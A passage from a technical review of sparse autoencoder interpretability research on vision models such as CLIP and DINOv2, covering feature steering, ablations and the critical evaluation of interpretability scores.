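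The Contextual Dependency Score (CDS) measures how far a feature's activity moves between two crops of the same image. Ro and colleagues take the five images on which the feature is strongest and cut two crops from each, one shifted by a single patch relative to the other. Nearly every patch appears in both crops with the same pixels, but its position and some of its surroundings differ. A local feature should be active on the same patches in both crops. The movement is measured with the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the activity in one crop's map would have to move to match the other's. The CDS is this distance divided by the diagonal of the grid the crops share.

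In CLIP ViT-B/16, the two crops share 13 × 13 patches, and the diagonal of this shared area is 13√2, or about 18.4 patches. A feature that is active on the same single patch in both crops scores 0. If the activity moves five patches to the side, the score is 5/18.4, or 0.27. Ro and colleagues counted features scoring above 0.14 as global for this model, because the scores form one large peak below that value and smaller ones above it. By this rule, 7,247 of the 24,576 features are global.

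Global features activate mostly on outlier tokens, a few patch tokens with unusually large values. Earlier research found that these tokens tend to appear in plain areas of background and hold information about the whole image. In ViT-B/16, the total activation of the global features averaged 83.45 on outlier tokens and 1.66 on other patches, while for local features the averages were 10.39 and 31.51. A heatmap of a global feature may therefore highlight a patch of sky even when the feature has nothing to do with sky.

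Ro and colleagues then subtracted one group's contribution or the other's from the patch tokens and trained new linear classifiers on what remained. They tested classification on ImageNet and segmentation on ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with labelled regions. The segmentation score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area, averaged over classes.

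| Model and task | Original | Without global features | Without local features |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/16, classification | 74.82 | 75.54 | 64.86 |
| L/14, classification | 80.82 | 81.28 | 78.30 |
| L/14-336px, classification | 80.69 | 82.11 | 82.89 |
| B/16, segmentation | 25.87 | 26.02 | 11.65 |
| L/14, segmentation | 26.66 | 26.44 | 13.89 |
| L/14-336px, segmentation | 24.89 | 24.00 | 15.48 |

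Removing local features severely damaged segmentation in all three models, which is good evidence that these features carry information about what is where in an image. But the local group is also much larger, so removing a random group of the same size would have been a useful comparison. The classification results are harder to interpret. In the L/14-336px model, removing either group improved accuracy. Ro and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, so these scores measure how easily a linear classifier can use the remaining information, not which features CLIP uses when it matches an image to a caption.

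### How features change with further training

Engineers often adapt CLIP to a specialised task by training it, or a small addition to it, on a few more examples. Adaptation could create new features, or it could keep the existing features but change which images activate them and which classes they support. Lim, Choi and colleagues study this with PatchSAE, an SAE for CLIP's patch tokens, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (2024). According to Ro and colleagues, PatchSAE sorts features by how they activate on individual classes and across whole datasets, then ablates features to measure their influence on classification. Adaptation remaps some visual concepts, according to the paper's title.

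This kind of comparison can easily miss new features. A dictionary trained on the original CLIP has no atoms for directions that only the adapted model uses, so these would appear as reconstruction error. The conclusion that adaptation mostly reuses old features also requires evidence that the old dictionary still reconstructs the adapted model's activations well.

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) study features as a vision transformer first learns them. They trained a separate SAE on the CLS token at each layer and at many points in training, then matched features that rank images in a similar order. Early in training, the layer where a feature is easiest to detect often changes, more often to an earlier layer than to a later one. Deeper layers settle sooner. The evidence is correlational, so it shows where information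 is available but not which layer's copy the model uses.

### Removing a feature and watching the output

Stevens and colleagues tested some of their features by changing them, with a procedure that avoids a problem common to many edits. Putting an SAE's reconstruction into a model changes the output even if nobody has edited a feature. They therefore compute the error x − x̂, edit the feature strengths, decode them and add the error back. When they change feature i from strength fᵢ to f′ᵢ, the new activation is

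x′ = x + (f′ᵢ − fᵢ)dᵢ

The edit moves the activation along one atom and leaves everything else alone, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

Researchers tested CLIP features by training a linear classifier to recognise 200 bird species from CLIP's CLS token, with an accuracy of 79.9%. In a photograph of a blue jay, they selected the wing and found a feature whose top images show blue feathers. When they suppressed it, the classifier's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a "yellow feathers" feature changed the answer from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, and suppressing a dark necklace feature changed it from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace. Each new answer is close to what a birdwatcher would say if the marking were missing.

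For DINOv2, a linear segmentation head was trained and features were suppressed on every image patch at once. Without the "sand" feature, the head labelled a beach as "earth, ground" and "water", while the labels for the rest of the scene stayed mostly the same. Without a "bed" feature, it labelled the bedspread as a table and the pillows correctly. Suppressing a feature for cars also removed a van from the segmentation, which suggests that "car" is too narrow a name for the feature.

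Stevens and colleagues conclude that the features are functionally independent. But if suppressing a feature means setting it to zero, the formula gives x′ = x for any patch where the feature was already inactive. Such a patch can change only through attention in the one transformer layer after the edit. The stable surroundings therefore show mainly that the sand feature is active only on sand. A feature that overlapped with others on the same patch could produce the same result just as easily.

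The larger weakness is that these are selected examples. Stevens and colleagues give no success rate, no comparison with random features and no count of edits that did nothing. The bird results are convincing evidence that such edits can work, but they don't show how often editing a feature with a clear set of top images has the expected effect.

### How many CLIP features can be steered

Joseph and colleagues tested features in bulk. They gave CLIP a vocabulary of 5,000 words, set one feature at a time to a fixed strength across all patches and recorded how the probabilities of the words changed. Their steerability score S adds up the squared changes. If a feature moves nearly all the probability to one word, S is close to 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over n words that were unlikely before, the score is

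S = n × (1/n)² = 1/n

They called a feature steerable if S exceeded 0.10, which corresponds to fewer than ten equally likely words.

In CLIP's twelfth and last layer (layer 11, counting from 0), 1,322 of the 12,000 sampled features, or 11%, were steerable. Steering about 100 of these moved all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon". Across the deeper layers, the steerable share was typically 10–15%.

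The remaining features spread probability over hundreds or thousands of words or had almost no effect. Joseph and colleagues suggest that these features may not matter to CLIP's output, that they may work only together with others, or that the vocabulary may lack a suitable word. One feature raised the probability of "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", which suggests a clear meaning that has no single word for it. A high score doesn't guarantee a clear meaning, because a feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score 0.5.

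Joseph and colleagues also compared features with neurons, the 768 individual coordinates of the residual stream. Steering a quarter of the layer's features (12,000) reached about 550 words, while steering a quarter of its neurons (192) reached about 50. They therefore claim that features give ten times better coverage, but the neurons reached more words per unit tested. The SAE's advantage in this experiment comes from supplying many more directions to try, which may still help an engineer who wants to control a particular concept.

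### Suppressing unwanted features

A more practical test is whether removing features fixes a known fault. On Waterbirds, ablating SAE features chosen under the looser selection rule raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background to 36.6%. The controls suggest that this gain is real, since ablating random SAE features never raised that accuracy above 22.59%, and ablating selected neurons left it at 22.43% at every layer.

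In the second task, CLIP has to classify gender in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Hair colour can mislead it because blond hair and gender are correlated in the data. Joseph and colleagues removed features that were stronger on blond people than on others. Accuracy on the worst combination of gender and hair colour rose from 77.78% to 81.11% at layers 7 and 8 under the stricter rule, and to 86.67% at layer 9 under the looser one. Removing random features gave at most 78.89%, and removing neurons gave at most 80.56%.

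The stricter result is less impressive than it looks. The reported values all fit a set of 180 photographs, and if that was the number used, the increase from 77.78% to 81.11% is only six photographs. Joseph and colleagues also report the best of up to five SAEs for each layer but compare it with only one set of neurons, so the SAEs had more chances to do well by luck. The increase to 86.67% would be 16 photographs, which is harder to explain by luck.

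The best layer differed between the tasks. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse properties such as backgrounds are easier to separate in early layers, before they mix with other properties, and local ones such as hair in later layers, but two tasks are too few to test this.

The third fault is that CLIP may classify a photograph of something else as a tiger if someone writes "tiger" across it. Joseph and colleagues selected last-layer features that became stronger when they added text to images, along with features whose directions were similar. Ablating these 495 features raised accuracy on three benchmarks of such typographic attacks from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by 0.7 percentage points. Defense-Prefix, an existing method that adds a learned token to CLIP's text input, did slightly better than ablation on two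 of the benchmarks and slightly worse on one (73%, 66% and 83%). Using both methods matched or beat either one alone on all three (73%, 67% and 88%).

This is probably the best evidence in these experiments that SAE features are useful for control. Removing these 495 features together reduces CLIP's mistakes, but that doesn't show that each one detects text.

### Steering through a language model

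Many systems connect an image encoder to a language model. In the widely used LLaVA, a small trained projector converts the encoder's patch tokens into vectors that the language model can process alongside words, so an edit to the encoder can change what the language model writes. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing SAE features in CLIP's encoder steered LLaVA's text without any change to the language model. The features must therefore carry information that the language model uses, even though the SAE learned them from the encoder alone. The paper also proposes a score for how monosemantic a feature is.

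Editing features can also help to label them. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model a plain white image and added one feature's direction, multiplied by a fixed strength, to every token in the encoder. They then asked the model to describe the image and used its description, for example a dense cluster of thin branches, as the feature's label. The method needs no example images and only one run of the model per feature.

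They trained dictionaries of 8,192 features on the middle layers of the encoders in Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. For comparison, they took the five images that activated each feature most, either masked the inactive patches or overlaid a heatmap, and asked each model to describe what the images had in common. To score a description, they generated images from it and checked whether the feature was stronger on these than on random photographs. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the feature was always stronger on the generated images.

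| Method | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top images with masks | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| Top images with heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Steering plus top images with masks | 0.788 | 0.823 |
| Steering plus top images with heatmaps | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone gave worse descriptions than top images alone, but combining the two gave the best descriptions. Random vectors of the same length and directions taken from other, randomly chosen features both did substantially worse than the real features. These controls matter because a language model can produce a fluent description of almost anything. Scores also rose as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters.

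Steering can also correct a typical error in labelling features by their top images. If a feature for branches is strongest on photographs of birds on branches, a model labelling it from those photographs may well describe the bird. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the overlap between the described object and the active patches differed most between the two methods. For each encoder, the heatmap version named an animal where steering named the background in 125 of these features. With masks, this happened in only 23 cases for Gemma 3 and 19 for InternVL3. Because they selected these features for large differences, we can't infer from the counts how common the error is in the whole dictionary.

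Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, use an existing SAE for the language model, whose features already have labels, instead of training one for vision. They train the projector so that this SAE can reconstruct the image tokens. An image patch that shows a dog can then activate the language model's "dog" feature. Adding the "cat" feature to these patches changed "A running dog" to "A running cat" and preserved the rest of the description. They report improvements of 35% in removing objects and 47% in replacing them over the best methods that edit the vision encoder. However, the extra training makes the system easier to edit, so these results are weak evidence about an ordinary LLaVA.

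Local edits of this kind depend on the encoder. Kravets and colleagues measured how often the token that most strongly activates an object's feature lies within the object's bounding box. With the smallest language model they tested, it did 92.7% of the time for DINOv2 and 20.1% for CLIP. This seems to conflict with Ro and colleagues' finding that most CLIP features are local, possibly because Kravets and colleagues looked only at the strongest token, which in CLIP may often be an outlier token in the background.

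### Steering an image generator

Text-to-image diffusion models turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by an encoded prompt. Olson and colleagues trained an SAE on the second-to-last layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, treating each word token as a separate example. To steer the generator, they add a feature's direction to the encoded prompt and push the model away from pictures that lack the feature. For each feature, a vision-language model compares four pairs of pictures, made with and without steering, and labels what changed, with labels such as "desert", "neon", "elderly" and "blonde hair".

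They then used CLIP to measure how well the pictures matched the text for 100 prompt-label pairs. The original pictures had a similarity of 0.264 to their prompts. Steering lowered this to 0.216, and adding the feature's label to the prompt raised it to 0.228. The rise is statistically significant (p < 0.0001) and suggests that the steered pictures show the named property, but the drop from steering was four times as large. Adding the label might also raise the score of any picture, so it would help to know how similar the original pictures are to the extended prompts.

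The method did not transfer easily to Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer model with three text encoders. Olson and colleagues found the model substantially harder to steer and many of its features hard to interpret. In both models, the edit changes the encoded text, so the results are about features of prompts, not how the generator represents the image.

### What an edit proves

An edit shows that moving an activation along a direction changes the output. This is stronger evidence than the images that most strongly activate a feature, but how much stronger depends on the size of the edit and what researchers compare it with.

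| Study | Edit | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stevens and colleagues | Suppressing one feature in selected images | The output before the edit |
| Joseph and colleagues | Setting single features to a high value | Neurons |
| Joseph and colleagues | Setting groups of features to zero | Random features and neurons |
| Ro and colleagues | Subtracting groups of features, then training a new classifier | The original tokens and the other group |
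| Ferrando and colleagues | Adding one feature to a white image | Random vectors and shuffled features |
| Olson and colleagues | Adding one feature to an encoded prompt | The picture without steering |

Large edits can push activations far outside anything the model normally produces. Joseph and colleagues set features to a strength of 150 because higher values had no further effect. The likely reason is that CLIP rescales each token before computing its output. If an activation of length 10 receives an addition of length 150 at right angles to it, the result has length √(10² + 150²), or about 150.3. After rescaling, the original content makes up only about 7% of the length, so the photograph hardly matters. The test then measures which words the feature's direction points to, which is useful but doesn't show how CLIP classifies an ordinary photograph.

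Even if each feature is limited to the highest strength it reaches on real images, the combination of strengths may be unnatural. On Ferrando and colleagues' white image, the feature is equally strong in every patch, including the corners, which would rarely happen in a photograph. Setting a feature to zero is a milder edit, since most features are at zero most of the time. But the classifier's training images did not include a blue jay with all its markings except the blue feathers, and this may affect its output. In a robot, the effects of an unnatural edit can also build up over a rollout.

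Even a natural edit with a clear effect doesn't prove that the feature's label is right. If the "blue feathers" feature actually represented blue jays as a species, suppressing it would also make the classifier choose another bird, quite possibly a similar one. Suppressing the feature on other blue birds, such as indigo buntings, could distinguish the two labels, because it should change the classifier's answer only if the feature represents blue feathers. Adding the feature to a grey bird would be another test. Stevens and colleagues show edits with the effects expected from their label, but don't report any that would distinguish it from competing labels.

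Labeling a feature in two independent ways also helps, because each method makes mistakes that the other may avoid. One description comes from the images that activate the feature most, and the other comes from steering the feature and observing the effect on later layers. Ferrando and colleagues compared the two descriptions of each feature and found that the closer they were in meaning, the better the description from top images scored on generated pictures. Both descriptions can still share an error, especially when the same language model writes them, but checking whether they agree is an easy way for researchers to decide which of several thousand labels to trust first.

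## Whether a feature matches a human concept

A feature's top images can support the wrong label because they often share more than one property. For example, Klotz and colleagues looked for the feature that best matched the label "sports ball" in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The four images that activated it most strongly all related to tennis, and one showed no ball. "Tennis" would probably be a better label, but someone who expected a ball could easily miss this.

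Top images also show only a small part of what a feature does. If a feature is active on 10,000 images, the ten strongest are 0.1% of them, and something else may cause the weaker activity. Top images also can't reveal cases where the concept is present but the feature is inactive, which feature absorption can cause. In the language model GPT-2, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found that rarely active features stayed active on about 65% of paraphrases when the SAE kept 32 features per token, and on 50% when it kept 128. Such features may still look coherent on their top examples.

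A label needs evidence that the feature is active only when the concept is present (precision) and whenever the concept is present (recall). Several scores are meant to measure how well features match concepts without a person inspecting every feature, but they often give conflicting results.

### The monosemanticity score

The monosemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues proposed, measures how similar the images are that activate a feature. A second vision model turns each image into a vector, and the similarity sᵢⱼ of images i and j is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The feature's strength on image i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is aᵢ. In the form that Chiaburu and colleagues use, the score for n images is

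MS = Σ aᵢ aⱼ sᵢⱼ / (n(n − 1))

where the sum runs over all pairs of different images. A pair adds much to the score only if the feature is strong on both images and the images are similar. The score needs no labels, and Pach and colleagues checked it against human judgement in a user study. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that many papers on vision SAEs skip this step and report only reconstruction and the structure of the dictionary.

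However, the similarity of the images that activate a feature doesn't reliably show whether the feature represents a single concept. A feature that is active on ducks in ponds gets a high score whether it represents ducks, water or the combination. A feature for the colour red, active on cars, apples and flags, may get a low score because the second model rates these images as dissimilar.

The formula also penalises rare features, because it divides by the number of all pairs, including those on which the feature is inactive. Suppose a feature is at full strength on ten nearly identical photographs out of 1,000 and at zero on the rest. Only 90 of the 999,000 ordered pairs contribute, so the score is about 0.00009. A meaningless feature that stays around half strength on every image would score 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 if the average similarity were 0.2, which is over 500 times higher. Dividing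 by the sum of the weights aᵢaⱼ instead would correct this, giving about 1 for the first feature and 0.2 for the second.

### The autointerpretability score

If a description of a feature is right, a reader should be able to use it to predict where the feature will be active. The autointerpretability score, which comes from research on language models, tests this with a language model as the reader. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images in five steps:

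1. Train an SAE on patch tokens.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a vision-language model, LLaVA 1.5, write a caption for each square.
3. Take the ten images that activate a feature most. Show a language model the captions of five of them, with the feature's strength in each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask what activates the feature.
4. Give the language model its own description and the captions of ten other images, five of them the remaining top images and five random. It predicts the feature's strength in each of the 160 squares.
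5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual strengths.

This is a stricter test than looking at top images, because the description has to work on images that weren't used to write it. The captions do contain relevant information. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled them, the average score of one SAE fell from 0.35 to −0.01.

A good score still doesn't guarantee a precise label. In one published example, the language model described a feature as responding to green vegetation and predicted its strength on test images with a correlation of 0.76. But among the squares used to write the description, the feature's strength was 6 on one captioned as blue and white sky, 6 on a leaf and 5 on a field of grass. "Outdoor background" may be a better label. Half of the test images come from the feature's top ten and half are random, so much of a description's score can come just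 from separating these two groups.

The score also depends on the language model and the captions. With the SAE fixed, it rose from 0.20 to 0.35 as the language model grew from 2 to 12 billion parameters. A caption that leaves out the relevant detail prevents an accurate prediction, however clear the feature is. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may therefore reflect the captions or the language model instead of the SAE.

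The researchers also compared the score with human performance. Sixteen people gave usable answers in a survey about two features, one for branches and one for water. The participants saw the images instead of captions, described each feature, and predicted its strength in each square as low, medium or high. For each image, the researchers computed how well the language model's and the participants' predictions each matched the true strengths.

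Images that were easier for the model also tended to be easier for people. The correlation was 0.62, but it is based on only 14 images, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.13 to 0.87. The language model outscored the average participant on both features, with 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water.

Both features were easy to describe, and most participants named them correctly. The survey therefore provides some evidence that the same images are hard for the model and for people. It can't show whether the score separates clear features from unclear ones, which is the score's main purpose, because the survey included no low-scoring features.

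### Do the scores agree?

Chiaburu and colleagues calculated both scores for 27 configurations, combining three types of SAE with three encoders (DINOv2, a standard vision transformer and SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP) and three image datasets. Every dictionary had 12,288 features, and the autointerpretability score covers the 200 most active ones left after filtering out very rare features. For each type of SAE, the table gives the range of variance explained and the average of each score over the nine configurations.

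| SAE | Active features per patch | Variance explained | Monosemanticity | Autointerpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 6,100 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 100 | 0.89–0.99 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

All the SAEs reconstructed the activations well, but no configuration averaged more than 0.43 on autointerpretability or 0.11 on monosemanticity. The two scores did not rank the SAEs similarly. Their correlation across the 27 configurations was about −0.3, which is not clearly different from zero with so few points. Neither score correlated strongly with any other measure, such as reconstruction, sparsity or the overlap between atoms. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single score of this kind is enough to verify that an SAE is interpretable.

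This conclusion seems right, but the monosemanticity formula may cause part of the disagreement because it penalises features for being inactive. For every combination of encoder and dataset, the ReLU SAE has the highest monosemanticity and the largest number of active features, while the matching-pursuit SAE has the lowest monosemanticity and the smallest number.

A larger problem is that many of these SAEs were hardly sparse. About half of all features were active on each patch in the ReLU SAEs, and about a fifth in the TopK SAEs. The ReLU SAEs thus used about 6,100 features to describe an activation of 768 numbers, or 384 for DINOv2. Their sparsity penalty had a weight of 10⁻⁵, at least 100 times smaller than the values Chiaburu and colleagues cite as usual. When so many features are active at once, there is little reason to expect each one to have a clear meaning.

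The low scores of the ReLU and TopK SAEs are therefore weak evidence against SAEs in general. The matching-pursuit SAEs are a fairer test, and they had the best average autointerpretability with nearly the same reconstruction quality. Density can't fully explain the differences in score, since the TopK SAEs were sparser than the ReLU SAEs but scored lower. Matching pursuit's average of 0.35 still leaves most of the variation in feature strength unpredicted, which may be partly due to the captions.

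### Matching features to labelled images

When people have labelled the images, researchers can compare features directly with the labels. Klotz and colleagues use two such datasets. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 312 attributes such as belly colour and bill shape. COCO has labels for 80 kinds of object.

Their MATCHScore treats a feature as simply on or off in each image and measures how well this agrees with a label. The measure is F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

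F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a concept is present in images 1 to 4 of 6.

| Feature | Active on images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| A or B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| D | all six | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Neither A nor B matches the concept well alone, but together they miss none of its images and add only one false alarm. Because of feature splitting, a test that allows only one feature per concept can underestimate how well the dictionary represents that concept. Klotz and colleagues therefore let a concept match a group of features, and they count the group as active when at least one member is active.

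Trying all possible groups would take too long, so a version of matching pursuit adapted to on-off values builds each group one feature at a time. The algorithm picks the feature that best matches the label, removes the images that feature covers, and repeats the search on the remaining images. It stops when another feature would no longer raise F1 or the group reaches its maximum size, usually three.

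The choice of the first feature matters. Feature D is active on every image, so it can't distinguish one image from another, yet its F1 is higher than that of A or B. If the algorithm picked D first, it would have no images left to cover and would stop at 0.80. Klotz and colleagues therefore prefer to choose features by F0.5, a variant that gives precision more weight. Feature A then scores 0.83 and D only 0.71, so the algorithm starts with A, adds B and reaches 0.89.

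The MATCHScore is the average F1 over all attributes. Larger dictionaries are more likely to match a label by chance, and even an untrained SAE with random weights scores better as its dictionary grows. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size when they compare dictionaries.

The MATCHScore measures how many of the chosen concepts a dictionary covers, not how many of its features a person could understand. It averages over attributes rather than features, so a dictionary could score well with a few hundred good features and thousands of meaningless ones. A feature for something nobody labelled, such as CLIP's Brazil feature, adds nothing to the score.

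Errors and gaps in the labels also affect the measured match between features and concepts. The group of features matched to "orange upperparts" was strongest on orange birds, but in three of the top four images the orange was on the underside, so they count as wrong under CUB's labels. These features seem to encode the colour without its location. For "striped breast", one of the top images was mislabelled. None of the top four images for "purple underparts" had the attribute, probably because too few birds in the dataset have it.

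### Changing one attribute of an image

A feature can match a label without representing it. If most birds with a striped belly in CUB also have a short bill, a short-bill feature would match the label "striped belly" fairly well. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues edit an image so that only one attribute changes, and check whether the features matched to that attribute change too. The edits in the previous section instead change features inside the network to see how the output changes.

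Klotz and colleagues built two sets of image pairs with Flux2, an image generator that can edit existing pictures. The first, synCUB, has 2,933 pairs covering 43 attributes. Each pair shows the same bird before and after a change to one attribute, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one. The second, synCOCO, has 2,534 pairs covering 79 kinds of object. The second image in each pair lacks one kind of object, such as an umbrella, and the rest of the scene stays the same. They only remove objects, because adding a car to a living room, for example, would produce an unrealistic image.

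Their Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, uses the groups of features that the matching step found. For each pair, a group scores +1 if it switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. With Δadd as the average for the groups that match the added attributes, and Δrem as the average for those that match the removed ones,

TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem

Suppose ten image pairs each show a bird's belly changing from solid to striped. The group for "striped" switches on in six pairs and off in one, so Δadd = (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5. The group for "solid" switches off in four and on in one, so Δrem = (1 − 4)/10 = −0.3. The TAPAScore is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, out of a maximum of 2. For synCOCO, which only removes objects, the maximum is 1. A short-bill feature that had matched "striped belly" by coincidence would not switch on or off, so it would add nothing to the score.

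The test depends on the quality of the edits. A classifier flagged suspicious pairs, and four of the researchers reviewed them. In a blind check, they rejected 10.7% of the synCUB pairs that the classifier had not flagged, so perhaps a tenth of the edits in that dataset are faulty. They reviewed every pair in synCOCO by hand.

Feature groups also respond to changes that should not affect them. When an edit left an attribute alone, the attribute's group still switched on or off 21% of the time in synCUB and 12% in synCOCO. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but in synCUB about one in five groups changed without a reason in the labels. Some of these changes may come from faulty edits, and others from counting any strength above zero as "on", which lets a tiny change switch a weakly active feature. For the same reason, the score does not register a large drop in strength that stays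 above zero.

### Trained SAEs, untrained SAEs and dictionary size

Klotz and colleagues applied these tests to CLIP and DINOv2. They trained JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on the CLS token, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features. All except the JumpReLU SAEs used 32 active features per image.

A useful score should at least be higher for a trained SAE than for one with random weights. The MATCHScore and the TAPAScore met this requirement for CLIP on both datasets, and the TAPAScore was almost zero for untrained SAEs. The average monosemanticity score barely differed between trained and untrained SAEs. A score for how well single features predict an attribute distinguished the two on COCO but not on CUB. A measure of how well the SAE preserves which images are close to each other was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

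This is good evidence that training produces features that correspond to labelled concepts, and that some popular scores can't detect that correspondence. The comparison is somewhat unfair because, as Klotz and colleagues acknowledge, the monosemanticity score is meant to rate single features, not whole dictionaries. But it does show that a high average monosemanticity score is not evidence of a successful dictionary.

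For every type of SAE, groups of up to three features matched the labels better than single features did. Even these groups scored lower than linear classifiers trained on the original activations, and much lower on CUB. The classifiers should do better because they learn from the labels directly, but the gap also shows that the encoders represent attributes that no small group of features isolates. The SAE may have failed to reconstruct this information or may have spread it over many features.

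The drawback of larger dictionaries was clearest for the TopK SAE on CLIP activations of birds. Its match with the labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but its TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, the TAPAScores of the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs fell once the dictionary grew beyond about 1,000 features, although their match with the labels did not get worse.

JumpReLU SAEs were an exception, with no severe decline on CUB and a drop in TAPAScore on COCO only at 4,096 features. The decline was also mostly milder for DINOv2, where the Matryoshka SAE responded best to edited birds at the largest sizes. The two scores were correlated across SAEs on the bird images but almost unrelated for groups of features on COCO. A good match with labels therefore can't replace the test with edited images.

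The recommendation of moderate dictionary sizes may not apply to the larger SAEs in other studies. Klotz and colleagues' largest dictionary is a sixth the size of Stevens and colleagues', and their smallest ones have fewer features than the activation has dimensions. CUB has about 6,000 training images, and each supplies a single CLS token. Reconstruction on CUB got worse as the BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries grew, which suggests that the larger ones had too little data. But too little data can't fully explain why the TAPAScore fell as dictionaries grew, because it also fell on COCO, where reconstruction kept improving.

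In TopK dictionaries of 1,024 features on CLIP, the match with labels got worse on both datasets when more than 32 features were active. The largest number tested was 128, an eighth of the dictionary. This result supports the suspicion that Chiaburu and colleagues' SAEs, with a fifth or half of their features active, were too dense for a fair test.

### Can random dictionaries do as well?

An untrained SAE is an easy baseline to beat, because nothing in it has adapted to the data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use harder ones, in which part of the SAE stays random while the rest learns:

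- **Frozen decoder:** each feature keeps a random direction, and the encoder learns when to activate it.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can change, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights produce each feature's score, while the threshold and the direction learn.

If a score measures whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, a fully trained SAE should clearly beat all of these. The main experiments use language models. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 active features per token.

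| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The second row gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the feature most closely related to a concept, such as positive sentiment, where guessing would give 0.50. For the third row, the researchers tried to change one property of a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88 on an autointerpretability test, in which a language model predicts whether a text activates a feature.

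Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong for several of their results. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline comes close on every measure. Across three layers and two types of SAE, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for detecting concepts and 20 of 30 for editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on autointerpretability.

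The soft-frozen decoder, which performs best overall, is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to the starting one, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The decoder can therefore learn a good deal about a concept within its limit, and the encoder, which has no such limit, can learn when the concept is present.

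Even so, an SAE can score well without a trained decoder. In one comparison with about 225 active features, the frozen-decoder SAE and the fully trained SAE both scored 0.70 at detecting concepts. One reason may be that language models already give related texts similar activations, so the texts that lie furthest along a random direction can share a theme. With tens of thousands of directions, some will also match a given concept by chance. When Korznikov and colleagues used the five best features instead of one, the fully trained SAE had a larger lead, scoring 0.85 against 0.80 for the best baseline, so its features may be more useful in groups.

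They also tested SAEs on artificial activations, made from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. When all directions were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions (BatchTopK found 3). The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other types 7–9%, and all four mainly recovered the common directions. If this also holds for images, rare attributes such as purple underparts would be the hardest to find in an SAE's dictionary.

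For vision models, Korznikov and colleagues offer only a visual inspection. They compared SAEs trained on four layers of CLIP with SAEs whose weights were entirely random. For features active on fewer than 0.1% of images, they looked at images from the top of each feature's activation range and from three weaker levels. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 had a clearer theme than the random ones, while many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They used neither a score nor raters who didn't know which SAE was which, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. Klotz and colleagues' comparison for CLIP and Olson and colleagues' count of features that fit a WordNet category are better evidence that training helps.

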